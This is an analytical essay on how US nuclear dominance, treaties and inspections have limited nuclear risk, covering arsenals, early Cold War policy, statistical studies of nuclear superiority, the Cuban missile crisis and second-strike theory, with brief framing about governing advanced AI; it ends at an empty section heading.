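# Dominance, treaties and inspections in limiting nuclear risk, and what they imply for governing advanced AI

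## What are the ways of limiting nuclear risk, and how can they be compared?

Nuclear risk is the chance that someone will use a nuclear weapon, together with the chance that more states will come to own one. No one has attacked with a nuclear weapon since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. In the 81 years since then, governments have tried to limit the risk in two main ways. One relies on the superior power of a single state, chiefly the United States, to deter rivals, protect allies and stop others from getting the bomb. The other relies on agreements, international bodies and inspections. The two have mostly run side by side, so it is hard to say what each achieved. The answer now also matters for advanced artificial intelligence, because powerful states face a similar choice there. One country or alliance could try to control the technology through its lead,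 or rivals could agree on limits and check one another's compliance.

### Four dangers and a race

"Nuclear risk" covers several dangers, and a measure that reduces one can worsen another. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Wan, 2019), a study for the United Nations disarmament research institute UNIDIR, identifies four ways a nuclear weapon could come to be used: in line with declared policy, through escalation in a crisis, without authorisation, or by accident. Because the list covers only use, it leaves out the spread of weapons to more states, which has occupied a large part of nuclear diplomacy. Adding spread, and counting accidental and unauthorised use as one, gives four dangers.

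Deliberate attack is the nuclear risk that states write policies about. Most nuclear doctrines centre on retaliation but are vague about when else a state might use nuclear weapons. The 2018 American policy review kept a role for nuclear weapons against "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", a phrase it did not define. Wan found that, as of 2019, only China and India had promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and India made an exception for a major biological or chemical attack.

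Escalation begins with a smaller fight. In February 2019, a militant group based in Pakistan carried out an attack in Kashmir, Indian aircraft entered Pakistani airspace in response, and the two nuclear-armed neighbours faced off over a captured Indian pilot. Such a sequence can end in a nuclear war that neither side wants if each misjudges where the other will stop.

Accidents and unauthorised launches can happen without a dispute between states, though a dispute makes them more dangerous. In 1979 a simulated Soviet missile attack entered the live warning system of the North American Air Defense Command, and word of the supposed launch reached the president's national security adviser before anyone discovered the mistake. In 1983 a Soviet satellite registered sunlight on high clouds as five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had no time for a systems check and, on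 instinct, reported the warning as a false alarm. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup cut President Mikhail Gorbachev off from the outside world, including his nuclear watch officers, and for a time the Soviet arsenal was out of civilian control.

Each new nuclear-armed state adds to these risks, because it brings its own doctrine, its own disputes and a warning system that can fail. Nuclear technology can also spread through trade. The Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted to selling it to Libya, North Korea and Iran over decades.

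Arms racing can add to the other four dangers, rather than being a separate fifth. *Three Truths About the End of New START*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as a cycle of action and reaction, in which one side builds up in direct response to the other. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Forces that can destroy an opponent's missiles on the ground give their owner a reason to strike first and the opponent a reason to fear a first strike. Just Security warns that in a crisis one side may misread the other's expansion, or even its routine military activity, as a sign that it means to escalate. Faster missiles and more weapons on alert leave less time to catch a false alarm. Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) argues that unlimited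 American and Russian arsenals also weaken the case for restraint everywhere else. Whether mutual fear drove the Cold War race is less certain than this account suggests. The historian Francis Gavin's *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* counts that belief among several that his field takes for granted and should re-examine.

Governments also disagree about what counts as reducing nuclear risk. In 2023 UNIDIR brought together 14 experts, some of them former officials, from the five states that the main nonproliferation treaty recognises as nuclear powers. In *Nuclear Risks*, their report on the meeting, Baklitskiy and Opatowski (2024) observe that some risk is intrinsic to nuclear weapons and critical to deterrence, because a threat that could never be carried out would not deter anyone. They add that one side often attributes all the danger to its adversary's conduct. Wan gives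 the example of taking missiles off high alert, which some planners see as a guard against accidental launch and others see as an invitation to a first strike.

### The arsenals in 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Together they had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired American, Russian and French warheads. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them American or Russian.

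| State | First test | Deployed | Usable stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | none confirmed | 0 | 90 | 90 |
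| North Korea | 2006 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The number of warheads peaked during the Cold War at about 70,300 in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally by the Federation of American Scientists. It has since fallen by more than four-fifths, mostly in the 1990s. The total still drops a little each year, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired weapons. The usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 in the year to January 2026, partly because the analysts revised their estimate for Russia. All these numbers are estimates, and they are getting harder to make. Britain stopped publishing figures for its operational forces in 2021, France announced in early 2026 that it would stop too, and the official Russian and American declarations ended with New START.

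### What a bomb needs

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, a mechanism to make the material explode, and an aircraft or missile to deliver it. The fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium, is the hardest part to obtain. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, and only about 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in mass, usually by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5% uranium-235 or less, while weapon designers usually want more than 90%. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and workers must then extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel in a chemical plant.

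Either route takes industrial facilities that are expensive to build and difficult to hide, whereas a small team can work on a bomb's design in ordinary buildings. But the same facilities serve civilian purposes. Every state that operates a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to make weapons material, according to an appendix that researchers of the International Panel on Fissile Materials wrote for Kristensen and Korda's chapter. The appendix estimates that at the start of 2025 the world held 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 565 tonnes of separated plutonium. International inspectors count highly enriched uranium in units containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Efforts to stop the spread of the bomb therefore concentrate on this material, whatever their method. Inspectors measure and seal it, and states that resort to force bomb the plants that make it.

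### Power and agreement

UNIDIR's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Illustrative Compendium* (2026) sorts a decade of proposals for reducing nuclear risk, drawn from official documents, into eight categories, including arms control, crisis management and changes in doctrine. A cruder division is more useful for asking who limits the risk and how.

Hegemony is a position in which one state has enough military, economic and political power to set and enforce rules for others. Containment is a policy of stopping a rival's expansion through alliances, deterrence and denial, without trying to destroy the rival. A state can contain a rival it does not dominate, as the United States did after the Soviet arsenal had grown to match its own. Both rest on the causal claim that power deters attacks and keeps other states from getting the bomb. On this view, a rival that expects ruinous retaliation does not attack.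 An ally under extended deterrence (a promise to defend it, with nuclear weapons if necessary) has less need for its own bomb. A government that wants one anyway risks losing trade, technology and protection, or having its nuclear plants bombed. If the claim is right, danger should fall as the leading state's margin of power widens and rise as it narrows. Gavin gives the claim some support, since he thinks American efforts were a key factor, and perhaps the main one, in determining which states went nuclear.

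A cooperative institution is a treaty, agency or standing arrangement through which states limit themselves and check one another. Its defenders claim that agreements remove reasons for conflict and reveal cheating. In FOX 41 Yakima's *Last nuclear weapons limits expired*, the Harvard scholar Matthew Bunn explains that limits on especially dangerous types of weapon reduce the incentive to strike first, and that a state that accepts limits on the forces it aims at a rival looks less intent on destroying that rival. Checking matters because a state that expects to spot a violation early can risk not arming against one. The Strategist's *Weakening nuclear arms control increases risks of crisis escalation* (2026) attributes much of the Cold War's stability to agreed rules and verification rather than trust. On this view, danger should rise when a treaty lapses, even if the balance of power does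 not change.

A rival explanation requires neither a dominant state nor a treaty. Scholars of the "nuclear revolution", among them Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz, hold that once two states can each retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, neither will dare to start a major war, and extra warheads add no security. Some of these scholars even expected new nuclear states to grow cautious, which would make the spread of weapons less alarming. In *Rethinking the Bomb*, Gavin grants that the theory helps to explain why the great powers stopped fighting one another. He finds it much worse at explaining why the United States kept seeking nuclear superiority and worked hard to keep other countries, including friendly ones, from getting the bomb. American policy may have reduced the risk in ways that mutual fear alone did not, or it may have been an unnecessary expense.

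### One history

Historians cannot rerun the Cold War without the American arsenal or without the treaties. Gavin calls explaining a war that never came a "methodological nightmare". Some seventy years ago, most responsible people expected a third world war. Deterrence plausibly explains why they were wrong, but he points out that nuclear weapons also produced the worst crises of the period, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He wonders whether two blocs without the bomb might have balanced each other and grudgingly left each other alone. It is therefore unclear whether nuclear weapons raised or lowered the risk of war, let alone which policy deserves credit for avoiding it.

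The effects of these policies are also hard to separate because states pursued them at the same time. Under Presidents Nixon and Ford, the United States signed arms control agreements with Moscow while building more accurate and better-hidden weapons. John Mauer, whom Gavin quotes in *Rethinking the Bomb*, interprets this as a single strategy of racing where America was ahead and using treaties to hold the Soviet Union back where it was strong. The two enemies also used their power together to keep other countries from getting the bomb. We therefore can't attribute a quiet decade in such a period to power or cooperation alone. Comparing states inside a treaty with states outside it doesn't help much either, because states choose what they sign, and those that renounce the bomb may be the ones that never much wanted it.

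The long absence of nuclear attack looks like strong evidence that something worked, and a simple calculation can test how strong it is. If the chance of an attack is the same every year, *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of 81 years without an attack is (1 − *p*)^81.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without an attack | Chance of at least one attack in the next 81 |
|---|---|---|
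| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 44% | 56% |
| 3% | 8% | 92% |

The record is about eleven times as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1% as if it is 3%, which gives good reason to doubt the higher figure. But it is only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, so it is weak evidence for choosing between those two, even though one risk is ten times the other.

The record is even weaker evidence of whether a policy worked. If the risk would have been 1% a year without some treaty or alliance, and the policy cut it to 0.5%, that would be a great achievement. But it would raise the chance of 81 quiet years only from 44% to 67%, a difference no one could detect from a single run of history.

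The risk has not been constant, and allowing for this makes the record even harder to interpret. Suppose one crisis had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war, and the risk in each of the other 80 years was 0.1%. The chance of getting through the whole period without an attack would be 62%, the same as with a steady risk of 0.6% a year. So we cannot tell from the absence of attacks alone whether the world narrowly escaped war once or faced a mild danger for decades. Even if someone established that the risk had been low throughout, the reason could still be American power, the treaties, mutual fear or luck.

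Better evidence has to come from events that are more common than nuclear war or that leave documents behind. Governments have started weapons programmes and given them up, and newly opened archives in countries such as Brazil, South Korea and Sweden help show why. Inspectors have caught some cheats and missed others. False alarms and crises show how close leaders came to using nuclear weapons, but seldom which policy stopped them. The most useful cases are those where one kind of restraint changed while the other stayed roughly the same. The end of New START may become one of these, since it removed the limits on the two largest arsenals but left the arsenals in place. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear arms control and disarmament after New START* predicts that American and Russian increases would push China to build faster. The treaty lapsed less than a year ago, so it is too early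 to tell whether that will happen.

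## Did American nuclear dominance make war less likely?

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. If superior power prevents war, the effect should be easiest to find in those years. After that, the United States still had more weapons, but its rival could also do terrible damage, so American superiority may have had different effects.

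### A monopoly with few bombs

The American nuclear monopoly was much weaker than it looked. The U.S. Department of Energy's 1993 fact sheet, *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, gives the official stockpile numbers. Older estimates, still common in the literature, are higher. They appear, for example, in Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, in a standard work of American historical statistics.

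| Year | Official count | Total explosive power (megatons) | Gartner's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

Even the official count overstates what the air force could have done at short notice. The early bombs were stored as parts, and a team of 39 men needed about two days to assemble one. In 1948 only about 30 aircraft, all based in New Mexico, could carry them.

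Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a London conference in September 1945 expecting the bomb to make the Soviet Union more accommodating over Eastern Europe. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the weapon and conceded nothing, because Stalin had decided that looking frightened would only invite more pressure. Over the next three years, communist governments took full control of Poland, Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. Soviet troops did leave northern Iran in 1946, and President Harry Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no evidence of one.

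The hardest test came in Berlin, where Soviet forces cut the road, rail and canal links to the western sectors on 24 June 1948. The city lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Truman sent about 60 B-29 bombers, the type that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, to bases in Britain, but none of them was equipped to carry an atomic bomb. American and British aircraft meanwhile flew in food and coal for almost a year, until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

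The American nuclear monopoly did not deter Stalin from blockading Berlin, which started the most dangerous confrontation of the period. It may have deterred him from shooting down the transport aircraft, the obvious way to win. But he had reasons to avoid that even without the American bomb, since the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and the American economy was several times the size of his. The success of the airlift and a Western embargo on the Soviet zone of Germany are enough to explain why he lifted the blockade.

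The American monopoly also failed to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and probably sped it up. Within two weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme. The Americans and British tried to buy up the world's uranium, but Soviet prospectors found enough in Central Asia and occupied Eastern Europe. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet device copied. American intelligence thought a Soviet test was most likely in 1953, but it came in 1949. The error mattered because a policy of denial depends on knowing how long the lead will last.

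### Why the United States did not strike first

If denial was bound to fail, the United States could keep its monopoly only by force. The argument for a preventive war, or for an ultimatum backed by the threat of war, was that a war fought while only one side had the bomb would be terrible, but a later war in which both sides had it would be far worse. Anyone who thought the later war was likely therefore had a reason to prefer the earlier one.

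The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, made this argument several times between 1945 and 1948. He wanted the Western powers to threaten Moscow with war if it refused international control of atomic energy, which the United States had proposed in the 1946 Baruch Plan. He expected the Soviet government to give in. He later denied ever favouring such a threat, then admitted in a 1959 television interview that he had. John von Neumann, the mathematician who co-founded game theory and helped design the plutonium bomb, went further. He thought war with the Soviet Union was almost certain and saw no point in waiting for it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat.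 In 1950 the air force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could wipe out the Soviet bomb plants in a week if ordered to.

The military plans show the flaw in this logic. In May 1949, a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed the existing war plan, an attack on 70 Soviet cities with 133 atomic bombs. They estimated that the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but that it would not by itself make the Soviet government surrender or seriously impair the Red Army's ability to overrun Western Europe. The United States had meanwhile cut its forces from about 12 million in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. It would therefore have lost the allies it meant to protect at the start of a preventive war, and the war would have continued for years.

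The United States never had a force large enough to win quickly while the Soviet Union was unable to hit back at American allies. By the time the American arsenal could do much more damage, the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too. The U.S. Department of Energy counts 1,169 American weapons in 1953. For the same year, CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table of estimates from an Indian disarmament coalition, lists 120 Soviet ones.

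Moral objections also mattered, though it is hard to say how much they would have counted if the military prospects had been better. In a broadcast in September 1950, Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators. NSC 68, a secret strategy paper that the State and Defense Departments had written that spring, concluded that a surprise attack would not work, then added that it would be "repugnant to many Americans". President Dwight Eisenhower's government reconsidered preventive war and also rejected it. Some writers now apply the timing argument to a rival's AI project.

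### From patience to nuclear threats

The policy that the United States did adopt began with George Kennan, a diplomat at its Moscow embassy. In February 1946 he sent Washington a telegram of more than 5,000 words on the sources of Soviet hostility. He argued that Soviet leaders needed an outside enemy to justify their rule, so goodwill would not change their conduct. But he also argued that they had no timetable, took few unnecessary risks, and usually backed off when they met strong resistance. In a July 1947 article in *Foreign Affairs*, signed "X", he recommended a "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment" of Russian expansion. He thought that if the West held on, the Soviet system might break up or mellow because of its own failures.

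Kennan had mostly political and economic resistance in mind. He cared about a few industrial regions, above all Western Europe and Japan, and thought poverty and demoralisation there were more dangerous than a Soviet invasion. The first large measures fitted this view. In 1947 Congress voted $400 million for Greece and Turkey, and the Marshall Plan followed with about $13 billion to rebuild Western Europe. The North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949 added a military promise that the United States did not then have the troops to keep.

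The Soviet test that August removed the simplest way of making the promise credible. On the same day in January 1950, Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb and a review of strategy, which became NSC 68. Its main author was Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan as head of policy planning at the State Department. NSC 68 forecast that by 1954 the Soviet Union would have about 200 atomic bombs, enough to cripple the United States in a surprise attack. Nitze's team compared four options: carrying on as before, withdrawing into isolation, going to war, and rapidly building up both conventional and nuclear forces. They chose the build-up. They also rejected a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which Kennan had favoured, because the Soviet advantage in troops would then be decisive in Europe.

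Truman hesitated over the cost of a military buildup until North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. American military spending then more than tripled by 1953. Stalin had approved the invasion when the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had perhaps five. In autumn 1950 China, which had none, sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers against the Americans. The two decisions are strong evidence that a huge nuclear advantage did not by itself prevent war where the other side doubted that Washington would use its bombs.

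Eisenhower thought that spending on such a scale would ruin the economy, and he relied on nuclear weapons so that he could cut it. His policy paper of October 1953 treated them as available for use like other munitions, and in January 1954 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the country would answer aggression "by means and at places of our own choosing". Kennan's idea of patient resistance now depended on a threat to destroy the Soviet Union. By 1960, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, the stockpile held 18,638 weapons with a total explosive power of 20,491 megatons, over two thousand times the total in 1950.

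Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, blames much of this growth on rivalry between the armed services rather than on calculations of what deterrence required, and calls the target numbers arbitrary. The army told Congress in the 1950s that it needed 151,000 nuclear weapons for itself. A general who ran the bomber force wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles. Norris also doubts that technical leads were worth much, since the Soviet Union eventually matched them all.

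It is unclear whether American nuclear threats prevented a Soviet attack. The policy's defenders point out that Soviet forces never attacked a NATO member, but nobody has found a Soviet decision to attack that American bombs reversed, so Moscow may never have meant to invade. The crisis over islands off the Chinese coast suggests that threats could also encourage an opponent to build its own bomb. Rovner recalls in *Was There a Nuclear Revolution?* that in 1955 Eisenhower suggested nuclear weapons could be used "like a bullet or anything else". China stopped shelling the islands that spring, but Mao Zedong had approved a Chinese bomb programme that January, when the crisis was already under way.

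### Does the stronger side win?

A few cases from the 1940s and 1950s can't settle whether nuclear superiority helps a state get its way. In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies of the question that reached opposite conclusions.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, starts from brinkmanship, a model of crises in which neither side would begin a nuclear war on purpose but each can raise the risk of one until the other gives way. The side that will tolerate the greater risk wins. A simplified version of the reasoning shows where the arsenal comes in. Let *B* be what a government gains by winning the dispute, *C* what it would lose in a nuclear war, and *p* the risk of war if it holds out. Compared with giving in, holding out is worthwhile only if

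(1 − *p*)*B* > *pC*, which means *p* < *B*/(*B* + *C*).

A government that would lose 100 times as much in a war as it would gain by winning a dispute will tolerate about a 1% risk of war. If a larger arsenal could destroy enough enemy weapons to halve that loss, the government would tolerate about 2%. On this theory, the superior state wins disputes because it is more willing to risk nuclear war. Superiority would therefore make war less likely only if weaker states saw the imbalance and gave way early, or avoided the dispute altogether.

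Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argue that nuclear weapons are unusually poor tools for compellence, the use of threats to make an opponent change what it is doing or give something up. Deterrence, by contrast, aims to keep things as they are. Their first reason is that nuclear weapons are bad at seizing things. Pakistan could hardly use them to take Kashmir, because they would destroy the territory it wants. Their second is that a nuclear attack to gain something new would bring sanctions, isolation and perhaps war, and this harm would outweigh the value of something the attacker has been living without. The opponent knows this, so it has little reason to believe the threat.

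| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, 1946–2001 | More than 200 coercive threats by states with and without nuclear weapons |
| What counts as success | A state achieves its basic goals | The target gives in to a demand to change the status quo |
| Advantage tested | A larger arsenal than the opponent's | Nuclear weapons, and superiority in them |
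| Success rate with the advantage | 53% | 20% for nuclear-armed states |
| Success rate without it | 15% | Over 30% for other states |

Both studies' results also hold after adjusting for other influences, such as conventional strength. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) add in their book's *Roadmap for Part III* that nuclear-armed states don't get better settlements of territorial disputes either.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. In a March 2013 exchange with Kroenig on a political science blog, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) object in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part II* that several of the victories he counts are successes of deterrence. In 1995–96, for example, China held military exercises near Taiwan, the United States sent an aircraft carrier, and China did not attack. If American nuclear weapons helped at all, they helped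 to preserve the status quo. Other cases involve hardly any bargaining. In 1964 American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The case appears in the data as an American win, but Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) point out in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* that the United States won no concession from the Soviet Union and had not demanded one.

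In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, Kroenig (2013) answers that the line between deterrence and compellence is too unclear to justify excluding cases, and that it is safer to study every serious confrontation. This is a fair point for anyone asking whether dominance prevents war, since they are looking for successful deterrence. But it also means that the two results are compatible, because superiority could help a state keep what it has without helping it take more.

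How a study treats allies can affect its result. Kroenig compares countries in pairs. The Soviet Union got its way in the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961 with a smaller arsenal than the United States but a larger one than Britain or France, so he counted one loss and two wins for the side with more weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann say that this ignores the American promise to defend Britain and France, and that the effect of superiority disappears once the allies' weapons are counted together. Kroenig finds it absurd to credit Britain and France with the American arsenal in the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States pressed them to withdraw from Egypt. He prefers to drop every state that had a nuclear-armed protector, and reports that his result holds.

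Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, three Harvard researchers, ran a similar test in their draft paper *Survivability not Superiority* (2013) and found that Kroenig's link lost statistical significance without Britain and France. They had already found a deeper problem in the data, whose 52 observations are 26 pairs of countries, each entered once from either side. One side's victory rules out the other's, so the two entries carry much less information than two separate events. Kroenig had tried to allow for this by grouping the entries, but a coding error produced 17 groups instead of 26. In his original estimate, chance alone would produce a link this strong about 0.3% of the time. Correcting the error raised the figure to 3.9%, and a method better suited to small samples raised it to 7.2%, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

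Kroenig says the pattern is plain without this analysis, because at least one superior state achieved its goals in 11 of the 20 crises (55%), and at least one inferior state did so in only 4 (20%). If these 15 cases were tosses of a fair coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The pattern is suggestive, but 20 crises can hardly provide stronger evidence. Higgins and colleagues also show that the results depend heavily on individual judgments, such as whether India or Pakistan had the larger arsenal in 1999, when the published estimates overlapped.

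Both studies are limited by the fact that governments choose which disputes to enter. A state that expects to lose because its arsenal is too small can stay out, and then it never appears in the data. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both camps have neglected this. When states can see a crisis coming, those that remain in it are well matched in commitment and capability, so their arsenals won't predict the winner even if they determined who took part. Surprise threats are different because the target has no chance to stay out. Kroenig did apply a statistical correction for selection, but it is only as good as its model of crises that did not happen. This is the most serious gap for the question of war, because any wars or crises that superiority prevented are missing from both datasets.

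Looking for an average effect may also be a mistake. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that crises work in different ways, so superiority may help in some but not in others, and studies that pool them will give unstable results.

### Cuba, October 1962

Both sides of this debate cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence. In the summer of 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba, partly to protect its new communist government and partly to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range missiles. American superiority therefore helped cause the crisis. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October. Eight days later President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles.

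The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) puts the American stockpile at 25,540 warheads at the end of fiscal year 1962. There is no official Soviet figure, but CNDP lists an estimate of 3,322, which makes the ratio nearly eight to one. The gap was wider still in weapons that could reach the other side's homeland, since the Soviet Union had only a few dozen intercontinental missiles. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

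Kroenig attributes this to American nuclear superiority, and some participants saw it that way at the time. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, advised during the crisis that the American advantage in a general war was a reason to stand firm. But on the first day of discussions Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that the missiles in Cuba did not change the strategic balance at all, and Kennedy remarked that the Soviets could already blow up the United States. Twenty years later McNamara and five other former officials wrote that the crisis had shown how little nuclear superiority mattered.

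The settlement also looks less like a victory than it did in 1962. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. He also had a conventional advantage, because the confrontation took place 90 miles from Florida, where the American navy and air force could have overwhelmed the Soviet force. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that nuclear powers can sometimes coerce each other by threatening a limited conventional success, provided they can win without pushing the other side to escalate. A blockade backed by an invasion force fits that description well. Because Kennedy had both nuclear and conventional superiority, we can't tell from this case which one moved Khrushchev. It's also unclear whether his demand was deterrence or compellence. Kroenig points out that this depends on whether the status quo was the situation before the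 missiles arrived or after.

American leaders also knew less about the danger than they thought. The Soviet force in Cuba numbered more than 40,000 troops, several times the American estimate, and had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons that it could have used against an invasion. The American navy did not know that four Soviet submarines near the blockade line each carried a nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, American destroyers found one of them, B-59, and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The temperature inside was far above 40°C, and the crew had lost contact with Moscow. According to one officer on board, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, persuaded him to surface instead. Other veterans remember the details differently, and some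 doubt that a launch was close.

America's eight-to-one advantage did not protect against that risk. If anything, it made American commanders more confident, which made it easier for them to harass submarines whose weapons they had misjudged. Norris thinks the world was lucky that only one side had a mature nuclear force on high alert during the crisis, because two such forces reacting to each other's preparations would have been extremely dangerous. On that reading, American dominance did make the Cuban crisis safer than a similar one would have been ten years later, but because the Soviets were weak and restrained. This explanation doesn't require Khrushchev to have been intimidated.

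### Can a second strike be taken away?

Kennedy's remark fits the theory of the nuclear revolution, which Robert Jervis's 1979 essay *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* explains. Once both sides have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, neither can protect its cities by having more weapons, because the other side can still destroy them. A country that would lose its 50 largest cities gains nothing important from being able to destroy 200 of its enemy's. The outcome of a crisis then depends on how much each side cares about the issue and how well it tolerates the risk. In the formula above, *C* is a national catastrophe with or without superiority.

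Charles Glaser makes this objection to Kroenig's later book in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable. Being able to kill more people than the enemy can is little comfort if both sides would lose tens of millions. The reanalysis by Higgins and colleagues gives Jervis some statistical support. Using Kroenig's data, they found that states with an assured second strike did better in crises. This result held up under changes in method, while the link between nuclear superiority and success did not. They warn against relying on such a small sample, and that warning also applies to their own finding.

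American governments never behaved as if Jervis were right. *Rethinking the Bomb* describes how the United States, even after accepting equal numbers in the 1970s, spent heavily on tracking Soviet submarines and on intelligence for a first strike, and how Soviet leaders became unsure whether they could keep a secure second strike indefinitely. Rovner thinks Jervis's theory better explains behavior in crises, when very different leaders have repeatedly stepped back from using nuclear weapons.

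Keir Lieber and Daryl Press dispute the premise, arguing that a state must keep working to maintain its second-strike capability, which an opponent with better technology can erode. Their 2006 article *The End of MAD?* (mutual assured destruction) modelled an American surprise attack on Russia's long-range forces, then in poor repair, and concluded that it could plausibly destroy all of them. In 2017 they attributed this erosion to improvements in accuracy and sensors. They estimated that an American submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a hardened missile silo rose from 9% in 1985 to 80% in 2017. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* lists their work among several recent studies that reject the idea that rational states can ignore the nuclear balance.

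To see the effect of that improvement, suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 100 silos, and every warhead succeeds or fails independently. If each warhead has a 9% chance of destroying its silo, about 83 silos survive. At 80%, about four do, and the chance that none survives is only about 2% (0.96^100). The attacker can therefore expect to reduce the retaliation enormously but can't count on escaping it. Lieber and Press think a reduction that large changes what a government will risk. Jervis's followers reply that no president would start a war expecting to lose four cities, and that silos are easier to destroy than missiles on trucks and submarines, which move.

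A missile defence system that could never stop a full attack might still stop retaliation by the few missiles that survived a first strike. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty that had limited such defences, and built 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, officially against North Korea. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, to defend the country against attack from any adversary, including Russia and China. The plan includes interceptors in orbit, and Trump put its cost at $175 billion. In May 2025 Russia and China issued a joint statement condemning it as a threat to strategic stability. Russia had already developed a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a gliding warhead, which President Vladimir Putin presented as ways around American defences.

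China is the clearest current test of the argument. For decades it kept a small force, with about 20 long-range missiles in silos, and seemed to behave as Jervis would have advised. Lieber and Press considered that kind of force vulnerable. Since about 2020 China has built some 350 new silos and put more missiles on trucks and submarines. Its stockpile is still only a sixth of the American one, but aiming two warheads at each new silo would take about 700 of the roughly 1,770 warheads the United States has deployed. American superiority seems to have given Beijing a reason to build more weapons, just as it gave Khrushchev one.

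Both schools can explain China's buildup so far. On Lieber and Press's account, China is restoring a second-strike capability that American technology had put in doubt. Under Jervis's theory, a state should also make its retaliation secure, and the theory predicts that the United States will gain nothing by trying to outbuild China. The two schools differ over what should come next. If an assured second strike is enough, China can stop once its missiles would survive an attack and get through American defences. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, and better American missile defences would raise the number that Beijing thinks it needs.

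## Why did the plan for international ownership of atomic energy fail?

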